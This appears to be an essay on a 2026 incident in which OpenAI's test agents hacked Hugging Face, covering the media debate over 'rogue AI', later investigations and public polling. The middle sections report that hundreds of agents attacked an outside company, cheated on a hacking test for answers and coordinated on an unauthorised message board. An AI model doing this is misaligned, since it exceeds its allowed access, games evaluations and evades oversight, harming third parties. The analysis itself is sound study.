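The computer scientist Cal Newport made the fullest version of this argument. He said the test measures how well AI tools can attack systems, so the tools are meant to get round restrictions and break into servers. Language models often produce strange plans, and companies that let them act without supervision normally restrict them carefully. Newport cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had adopted more aggressive training methods to catch up with Anthropic and had been warned about a possible "breakaway hacking incident", and that some of its staff were unsurprised when one happened. He concluded that OpenAI had been sloppy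 and that there was no "rogue" agent.

Much of the disagreement was about the word "rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey says that the agent did what it was told, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replies that "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far outside what the developers intended, even without malice. OpenAI wanted the models to attack the practice targets, but breaking into another company was clearly not an acceptable way to pass.

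Hobbhahn has the stronger argument. A locksmith's apprentice who burgles a neighbour to find the answers to an exam is using skills from the syllabus, but isn't simply following instructions. That doesn't excuse the locksmith, and Hobbhahn also said that a company building AI has to be able to contain it. The two sides therefore disagree about the word "rogue" but largely agree about who was responsible.

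### The publicity reading

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, called OpenAI's announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing". She complained that it made the affair sound less serious than it was (Combs, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). In the headline, OpenAI said that the two companies had "partnered" to address a security incident. By her account, Hugging Face had caught someone using bots to exploit its weaknesses and then found out it was OpenAI. She would have expected a person to go to prison, but the press was discussing rogue models.

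Others made similar points. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins said that if he had committed a computer crime, lawyers, not marketers, would have written his press release. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked people to imagine a chemical company whose product had eaten through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood, a case in which nobody would marvel at the chemical. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, Heather Ceylan, head of security at the software company Box, said that both companies came out looking great.

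Anonymous commenters went further and called the whole thing a stunt. In *The first known runaway AI agent*, the technology blogger Martin Alderson thought most people held this view, judging by the comments he had read. Comments are a poor guide to what most people think, but this reaction was evidently common among those who posted. By 27 July, Wilkins (2026) was reporting in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* that weaknesses had begun to appear in OpenAI's account.

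Gebru and Hutchins accepted that the models had broken into Hugging Face but accused OpenAI of hyping the breach, while the commenters doubted that there had been a real accident at all, so evidence that the breach wasn't staged doesn't answer Gebru's accusation.

### How a failure can flatter

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and spreads the biggest claims made about a technology. Such criticism can persuade investors and customers who would discount a company's boasts about its own product, because a critic who calls the product dangerously powerful seems to have no reason to flatter it.

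Klonick applies the idea to the breach. She notes that OpenAI could have described a badly built test environment or a lack of monitoring, either of which would have made it look incompetent. Instead, it described models so capable and determined that they got out. "The apology doubles as an advertisement", she writes. OpenAI was also preparing to go public, when a reputation for having the most powerful models would be worth a lot of money.

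The disclosure gives her some support. OpenAI wrote that it had brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models' hacking abilities, and it encouraged other defenders to apply. It also included a chart comparing leading models on long hacking exercises. Both could help people who protect computer systems, but it is unusual to include them in an apology.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made the same charge more sharply. She said talk of autonomy or intent was a "convenient framing" because it relieved the company of responsibility and made its models look extremely powerful. These benefits reinforce each other, since it is harder to blame people for failing to contain a model that seems more powerful.

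Before July, Kayser-Bril (2026) had already argued, in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, that AI companies draw attention to so many possible future dangers that present ones get less. Kayser-Bril contrasted them with the American cigarette makers who met in New York in December 1953 and, faced with evidence that smoking was harmful, decided to call for more research.

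Strictly speaking, OpenAI's disclosure was ordinary hype, because the company was describing itself. Criti-hype began when campaigners and reporters repeated the description. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that this kind of storytelling works because journalists on deadline have to work fast. The outlet cites two headlines as examples. In one, CNBC reported that OpenAI's models broke out of their training environment. In the other, the broadcaster ABC7 reported that OpenAI said its technology "acted on its own".

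### The victim reported it first

The claim that OpenAI staged the breach fits badly with the order of events. Alderson notes that Hugging Face published its report five days before OpenAI said anything, and did not name OpenAI. A joint stunt would have required Hugging Face to make a false report to the authorities. If OpenAI wanted to show that open models are unsafe, Alderson asks, why did Hugging Face credit an open model with helping it understand the attack? He also questions how OpenAI would benefit, since he struggles to think of a worse headline than one about a dangerous AI escaping from a laboratory.

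The technology journalist Casey Newton was equally dismissive of people who had told him on the social network Bluesky that the breach was a sales pitch. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, he replied that OpenAI had lost control of its models, that the models had hacked a partner, and that the company had taken days to notice. He compared the commenters to people who say that climate scientists are in it for the money. Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI but shares an interest in people thinking that AI is powerful. His argument relies on public facts, though, and can be judged on them.

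Newton also addresses the "slightly stronger" claim that OpenAI gained by presenting a security failure as proof of ability. He doubts that any such gain could outweigh the harm of having a model that nobody can control and that might attack other companies. Williams had asked why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again. But a company harmed by an accident can still choose wording that limits the damage. Klonick's claim is about that choice of wording, and she quotes with approval the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote that the attack "was not a marketing pitch you morons".

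OpenAI's behaviour over the following week fits damage control better than a publicity campaign. Fortune (2026) reported that its president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions about the breach on 23 July, while executives at other AI companies demanded details. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page account with OpenAI's short list. The list said that the stronger of the models was a research prototype, which OpenAI had never meant to release and had since shut down. It would be strange to advertise a product and then announce that it was unavailable, although the prototype's reputation might have helped sell OpenAI's other products.

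OpenAI also had a reason to play down its models' abilities rather than boast about them. Under its safety framework, a model counts as a "critical" risk if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company has promised to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Newton thought the breach seemed to meet this description, and OpenAI did not answer when he asked.

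The commenters' version is therefore very probably false. Klonick's milder version is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured whether the breach made investors or customers think better of OpenAI.

### What came out in August

Most of these arguments took place before anyone outside the companies knew much about the breach. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, where earlier accounts had suggested one or two. METR also found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a shared board that nobody had authorised.

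OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the breach a "warning shot" for the company and the world. Its findings weaken Newport's view that there was nothing rogue about the agents. The agents were supposed to work separately, but found a way to communicate and divided up the work. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued. Most of the agents already had the answer they were looking for, but kept going because they wrongly believed the grading software would also check how they had got it.

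The same findings make OpenAI look more careless. Staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May. In early July, after the agents had caused an outage, a security team fixed the flaws it knew about and testing resumed. The people in charge still did not understand what the agents were doing. OpenAI's monitoring issued an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

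So the people who felt vindicated and the people who blamed negligence were both largely right. A company that has reason to think its models might break out has a greater duty to watch them, so a more capable model does not make the company less guilty, though the two views seemed opposed in July. Negligence remains less well examined. Higgins (2026) points out in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that METR's investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

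Higgins, a journalist, nevertheless thinks the coverage got worse in August. *Time* warned of AI forming its own societies, and a policy analyst told Politico that the message logs were evidence of "a whole emergent AI society". Higgins is right that this is a grand description of programs leaving each other notes about a test. But his own explanation, that the agents were coordinating as instructed, conflicts with OpenAI's account that it had not enabled communication in many of the environments where the agents communicated.

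### Did the models copy the films?

One person who wrote to Newton on Bluesky gave a different reason not to worry, saying the model was not sentient but "was trained on Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi". Mitchell had suggested much the same about the models that used blackmail in laboratory tests. A model in a locked test environment might continue the plot of a story in which a hacker or a clever machine gets out. On this view, the breach resembled the films because the films helped cause it, and it would not confirm anyone's forecast about what machines do when left to themselves.

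Newton answered that this was beside the point. He accepted that training text influences an AI's behaviour, and mentioned the term "hyperstition", an idea that comes true because people spread it. But he argued that if stories about rogue AI are self-fulfilling, people should be more worried, not less, and that a company whose data an AI is stealing will care very little where the AI got the idea.

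That is a good answer on behalf of the victim, but a developer needs to know where the behavior came from because that determines the remedy. If the stories were to blame, a company could remove some of them from the training text or add stories about machines that behave well. If the models learned to cheat because cheating earned them higher scores, the company would have to change how it scores them, and changing the training text would do little.

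OpenAI's investigation points mostly to the scores. Attempts to cheat became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training then reinforced them. The models also rarely gave up. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The company attributes the unauthorised messages to earlier training that taught models to work in teams.

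This sort of cheating doesn't require any knowledge of fiction. OpenAI's report describes a well-known program from about ten years ago that learned to play a boat-racing game. The program, which had not been trained on any stories, learned to score by hitting the same few targets over and over, and never finished the race.

Fiction may still have influenced the details. Some agents described themselves as a "swarm" or a "collective", words with a long history in science fiction, though programmers use them too. To find out whether fiction had a larger influence, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one without any fiction about machines, and give both the same impossible tests.

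### A switch for a machine nobody was watching

The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. "Powerful AI systems can go rogue", Lieu said. According to Klonick, the bill would apply to companies with $500 million in AI revenue, for models that took at least $100 million of computing to train. These companies would have to report safety incidents and be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day.

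The bill's thresholds are so specific that its sponsors had presumably drafted it before the breach and were waiting for an occasion to introduce it, which is how Kingdon thought focusing events often work. The breach gave them a reason to act that voters could understand at once. The bill's name also fits the plot of the *Terminator* films, in which people try to switch Skynet off.

Klonick sees this as the main problem with the rogue-machine story. A kill switch is meant for a machine that has become too powerful, whereas she thinks the breach revealed a company that had disabled its own safeguards and exposed a third party to harm, without outside oversight or clear liability. Most existing and proposed AI rules do not cover what a company does with its models internally, which is where this breach began. She would prefer compulsory incident reports, independent audits of how companies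 contain models under test, security standards for that testing, and rules on who pays for the damage.

The dates in OpenAI's report, which came out four weeks after her article, support her. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI did not notice until the 19th. A switch would have been useless for those eight days, because nobody at the company knew there was anything to switch off. The film is a mild form of misdirection because it draws attention to the difficulty of stopping a machine that fights back, when the difficulty in July was finding out that the agents had left.

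Klonick's contrast is a little too sharp, because people who are alarmed about a dangerous machine can support routine rules too. The bill would also make companies report safety incidents, which is the first item on her list. And not everyone in Congress asked for a switch. Representative Greg Casar called the breach "extremely alarming" and asked for regular independent safety testing and compulsory disclosure, much as Klonick did.

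### The same charge in autumn

In September the debate widened from the breach to whether AI could wipe out humanity. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade is over. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton called that estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC's *Newsnight*.

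Coxon's denial did not persuade Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argued that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". He reasoned that AI companies need enormous sums from investors, who must believe they are buying into the most powerful technology in history, and that a technology that could end civilisation sounds more powerful than any other. He noted that an open letter had given similar warnings in March 2023, before investors put in hundreds of billions of dollars more.

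In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball wrote that the industry had set the terms of the debate by "capitalising on a long cultural history of narratives about 'intelligent machines'". He argued that journalists assumed the people who build AI must know best, and hardly asked where their estimates came from. He thinks the technology companies have told the story of their own genius so successfully that they now believe it, and he does not accuse the researchers of lying.

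The journalist Karl Bode was the harshest critic of the coverage. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) wrote that the technology industry had talked the press into spending weeks telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. Some reporting may have deserved this criticism. But Coxon and Hubinger, as Ball quotes them, said nothing about awareness, which is part of the story of Skynet in the *Terminator* films.

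The charge of hype is stronger here than it was in July. Anyone who doubted the breach could check the victim's report, its call to law enforcement and, later, an outside investigation. There is no comparable evidence for an extinction that has not happened, and an estimate of 10 percent is one person's judgement. Newton's and Alderson's best arguments therefore do not help Coxon.

But the charge also proves less than its supporters suggest. Serazio says that the warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", and accepts that the risks may be real. That argument would apply to any warning from anyone in the industry, true or false, so it can't help a reader decide which to believe. It also doesn't easily explain why people give up well-paid jobs to issue the warnings, as Hinton did when he left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Ball's question about where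 the numbers come from is more useful, because researchers could answer it.

### What the films supplied

No one appears to have published a content analysis of press coverage of the breach, so claims about that coverage rely on examples that critics picked. The closest study, *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), covers AI news in general. It used language models to identify the morals of 12,924 English-language articles published since 2022 in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The North American articles were the most cautionary. American reporters may therefore have been ready to treat the breach as a cautionary tale whether or not they had *The Terminator* in mind.

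The films' clearest contribution was the name "Skynet Day." It conveyed in two words that a machine had escaped its makers, and it was much easier to remember than a phrase about an incident during model evaluation. Newport received more emails about the breach than about any other recent AI story he could recall, though he doesn't say how many of the writers were thinking of films.

Skynet was a poor comparison for explaining models that were seeking the answers to a test. Kellman and Bahr had better ones in the same article, including the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* working out how to open a door. Shea-Blymyer told NPR to picture a student locked in a room over the weekend with orders to behave as badly as possible, who gets out and breaks into the teacher's house for the answer key. His comparison explains the motive and also makes clear that someone gave the order and then left the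 student unsupervised.

The name Skynet also gave critics a claim that was easy to refute. Newport reassured his readers that "Skynet isn't about to gain sentience", which is true but doesn't address whether OpenAI's models had broken into another company. Kellman and Bahr had themselves written that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand". People who mainly remembered the headline could take Newport's reassurance as debunking the whole story. This looks like discounting, but the film was not the only cause, since the commenters who suspected a stunt mostly talked about money.

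In September, two months after publishing the article about Skynet Day, the Associated Press reminded journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) describes the angry response from AI enthusiasts. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* welcomed the advice and compared the agents to a child who guesses a hotel's wifi password. The AP also told reporters to explain who built a system and whom it could affect. This is probably the more valuable advice, since a reporter can avoid every humanlike verb and still not mention the company that built the system.

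In 1979 reporters at Three Mile Island knew a film whose villain was a power company, and it led them to ask what the company was hiding. The best-known story in 2026, the *Terminator* series, had a machine as its villain, which suited a company that wanted to talk about its machine. OpenAI's own wording probably mattered more than any film, since neither of the headlines quoted by Straight Arrow mentions one. The *Terminator* series also includes a company, Cyberdyne, which is developing the technology behind Skynet in the second film until the heroes blow up its laboratory. Kellman and Bahr's article does not mention Cyberdyne.

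## Did the incidents of 2026 change what the public thinks?

In September 2026 pollsters found that most Americans were worried AI might threaten human survival. The Hugging Face breach may not be the reason, because several poll questions asked both before and after July got nearly the same answers, and a second alarm broke out in September.

### The breach in a focus group

The closest thing to a direct test comes from *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by Engagious, a firm that tests political messages on small groups. It covers two rounds of groups with liberal and conservative men and women, held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about it from moment to moment.

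The scripts argued for safety rules, first citing present problems such as lost jobs and then future catastrophes. In the first round, people heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with a simple account of the breach. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible, including to conservatives, who grudgingly accepted regulation. They still preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that American rules would not bind China, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

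The second script also included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood. Participants responded by naming *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *Mission: Impossible*, *I, Robot*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious thinks the script's wording may have encouraged this. The admission apparently didn't hurt the message, as it should have if people automatically dismissed anything that reminded them of a film. It may even have helped by answering the obvious objection before anyone could raise it.

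This is weak evidence, though. Engagious does not report how many people took part or how they scored the scripts, and it was looking for messages that would build support for regulation. It also changed several things at once, adding the breach and the reference to Hollywood and replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The conservatives may have responded to the event, the films or a better script. Researchers could separate the effects of the first two by randomly giving people one of four scripts, with either the executives' warnings or the breach, and with or without the reference to science fiction.

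The participants did not hear the most alarming version of the story, because METR's count of roughly 700 attacking agents, which the Washington Examiner reported, came out six days after the last group met.

### What Americans said in September

In Quinnipiac University's national survey *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, 73 percent of adults were very concerned (38 percent) or somewhat concerned (35 percent) that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

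A Politico poll had produced a similar number two weeks earlier. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of this happening. The headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) overstates that result, since people can see a moderate risk without being afraid. On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that most wanted companies to slow development but not stop it.

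Three years before the breach, most voters already accepted that AI could threaten humanity. In an August 2023 YouGov poll of registered voters, 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans said AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). People can agree that AI could be a threat without being concerned about it, so these percentages are not directly comparable with the later figures for concern.

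When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose autonomous agents, even though the breach should have drawn attention to AI systems that act by themselves. The 33 percent may be higher than it would have been in June, but there is no earlier result to compare it with.

### The same question, before and after

Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's daily lives. In April 2025, 44 percent said more harm and 38 percent said more good. The split was 55 to 34 in the March 2026 poll, also published as *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 53 to 34 in September. Opinion therefore moved a long way in the year before the breach and hardly at all in the six months that included it. The March poll covered 1,397 adults and had a margin of error of 3.3 points, so the two-point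 drop in "more harm" since then is too small to show a real change.

Pollsters have also asked repeatedly whether AI is advancing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a result from February. YouGov asked in May (YouGov, 2026) and again from 25 to 27 July, when it polled 1,559 adult citizens within a week of OpenAI's disclosure.

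| Interviews in 2026 | Pollster | Too fast | About right | Too slow | None of these | Too fast, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–23 February | Pew Research Center | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| 9–11 May | YouGov | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| 25–27 July | YouGov | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% | 71% |

Among people with a view, the share saying "too fast" in YouGov's polls was 71 percent both in May and in July, after the breach. The overall figure was eight points lower in July, but 11 percent of people in that poll chose none of the three answers, whereas everyone in the May results chose one. An Associated Press-NORC poll in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), published on 8 October, suggests that little had changed by autumn.

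Trust in AI's ethical judgement was similarly steady. In YouGov's July poll, 73 percent did not trust AI to make ethical decisions. About eight weeks earlier, three-quarters had called it incapable of making them, according to *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026).

None of these questions is about machines escaping human control, and the July poll was taken so soon after the breach that many people had probably not heard about it. But if the breach had badly damaged the public's view of AI, the answers to at least one of these questions should have changed.

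### What was already changing

Some measures of opinion about AI had already been getting worse. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026, close to its 2023 level. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that 36 percent of Americans did not trust AI at all, up nine points from the previous August.

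Other measures were flat. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI makes people more excited or more concerned. In late June, 52 percent of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited, the same share as in summer 2023. The big increase came earlier, from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent the following summer. That period included ChatGPT's first months and the industry leaders' statement on extinction but no notable AI accident, so a popular product and a lot of argument about it seem to have been enough to raise concern.

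The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the best baseline because it interviewed mostly the same people twice, first in February and March and again between 16 June and 19 July, finishing two days before OpenAI's disclosure. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the United States went from 42 to 39 percent, which could be chance, while opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent. People can evidently change their minds quickly about AI when it affects their neighbourhood or electricity bill, without changing their view of the technology as a whole.

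### The gap between liberals and conservatives

Answers to one question about extinction did change a lot among liberals. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61 percent for liberals and 44 percent for conservatives.

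The increase among liberals could have happened at any time in those three years. The New Humanist cites a 2024 YouGov figure of 39 percent for all Americans, which suggests that most of the increase came after that poll. It could still have happened during the long period between the poll and the breach.

Party politics is a more likely cause than the breach. Researchers at Rutgers University asked people in late 2024 and again in summer 2026 whether they had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that confidence fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans, while the overall figure stayed at about 46 percent. Donald Trump returned to the White House between the two surveys, which might have pushed the two parties in opposite directions. It is not obvious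 that a change in how AI works would do that.

Democrats were already more worried about AI than Republicans before July. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans were very concerned about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called its risks very serious in a poll from 18 to 21 September. The questions differ, but the gap would probably have grown more if the breach had mainly frightened Democrats.

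The figure for conservatives stayed flat, while conservatives in the focus groups were persuaded by the breach, but both results can be right. Engagious made participants more receptive with complaints about jobs and children, then told them the story from beginning to end. Few conservatives elsewhere are likely to have heard it that way, and some will have heard that OpenAI was exaggerating.

### Separating the breach from the resignation

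The September polls also followed other alarming news. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His warning drew 142 million views on X within 36 hours, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Members of both parties reacted, including Senator Ted Cruz, who usually stresses beating China in AI but called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Quinnipiac began its announcement by mentioning "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", which could refer to the breach, the resignation or both.

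One more wave of polling in early August would have helped separate the effect of the breach from that of later news. Suppose that 60 percent of Americans were concerned about human survival in June and 73 percent in late September. If the figure in early August was 61 percent, the breach had little effect at first, and the later news probably caused most of the rise. If it was already 71 percent, the resignation came too late to explain most of the rise. Another wave in the first days of September would have shown the effect of the reports on the 700 agents. Pollsters would also need at least two readings from before July to see whether concern was already rising.

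The Annenberg panel was very well suited to this. Annenberg had surveyed it twice before the disclosure, and 93 percent of the people in the first round took part in the second. If Annenberg had surveyed them again in August and asked whether they had heard of the breach, it could have compared how views changed among those who had and those who hadn't.

Rutgers may already have part of the answer, because it surveyed 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August, some before OpenAI's disclosure and some after it. Comparing the two groups would work like the 1983 telephone survey about *The Day After*. Early respondents may differ from late ones, but the researchers could adjust for age, party and other traits. The combined results show that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent, but not when the rise happened.

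No pollster appears to have published how many Americans had heard of the breach. If 30 percent had, and the news made one in ten of them newly worried, national concern would have risen by three points, about the margin of error of a typical poll. Surveys could therefore have missed a real effect on the people who followed the breach. But no repeated question about AI shows a change between spring and autumn 2026 as large as the one that followed Three Mile Island.

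The breach probably had more effect on politicians. Axios describes Washington as "already rattled" by it when Coxon resigned, and Representative Ted Lieu used the September alarm to renew his push for a kill switch. Politicians already had public support for regulation. In March, 74 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that the government was doing too little to regulate AI. In Engagious' first round, before the script mentioned the breach, participants supported all six proposed measures whether or not they believed in a catastrophe. A focusing event can move an issue up the agenda when opinion about it is already settled, and the breach may have done so.

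### Warnings from people nobody trusts

AI executives make poor messengers about the dangers of AI. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 45 percent of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 percent answered "not so much", and only 3 percent trusted them a lot. Axios points out that when these leaders say future AI could be extremely dangerous, the natural reply is "Then why are you racing to build it?"

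Distrust gives people a reason to dismiss an executive's warning as advertising, but also to disbelieve the executive's reassurances, as the public came to disbelieve the owners of Three Mile Island. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. People who trusted the companies would have less reason to insist on this.

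Distrust alone may not explain why conservatives were indifferent to warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. In Gallup's polling, Republicans are the political group most likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, at 35 percent, though this was down from 41 percent a year earlier. Some conservatives may have ignored the warnings because they thought the companies could handle the danger. An account of OpenAI losing control of its own models would persuade these people more than another warning, because it would be evidence against the belief that reassured them.

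Coxon, a junior employee who had been at Anthropic for four months, said much the same thing its chief executive had been saying for years. Giving up his job may have helped the message spread, but view counts on X measure attention, and many viewers may not have believed it.

Americans who want rules don't have much faith in the people who would write them. The October poll found little confidence in either party's ability to manage AI. In the second round of focus groups, one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some liberals in those groups who backed the proposals expected companies to ignore them or officials to mishandle them.

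### Whether the alarm lasted

It is too early to say whether public concern will stay at its September level or fall. Pollsters tend to ask about a danger when it is in the news, so their results are likely to show concern at its highest. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, for example, responded to a week of warnings in September.

In October, about eight in ten Americans said in an Associated Press-NORC poll that they wanted AI kept under human control. That month KTRH's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026) reported that 57 percent viewed AI negatively, with hacking among their reasons. The breach may have contributed to the concern about hacking, but so might hacking by ordinary criminals. No pollster appears to have repeated the question about human survival in November or early December.

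Even if concern fell by December, that would not prove that people had forgotten, because concern can return with more news, as it did in the autumn after Three Mile Island. Quinnipiac's question about harm and good is the best one to track, because the answers have been stable since March and any large change would stand out.
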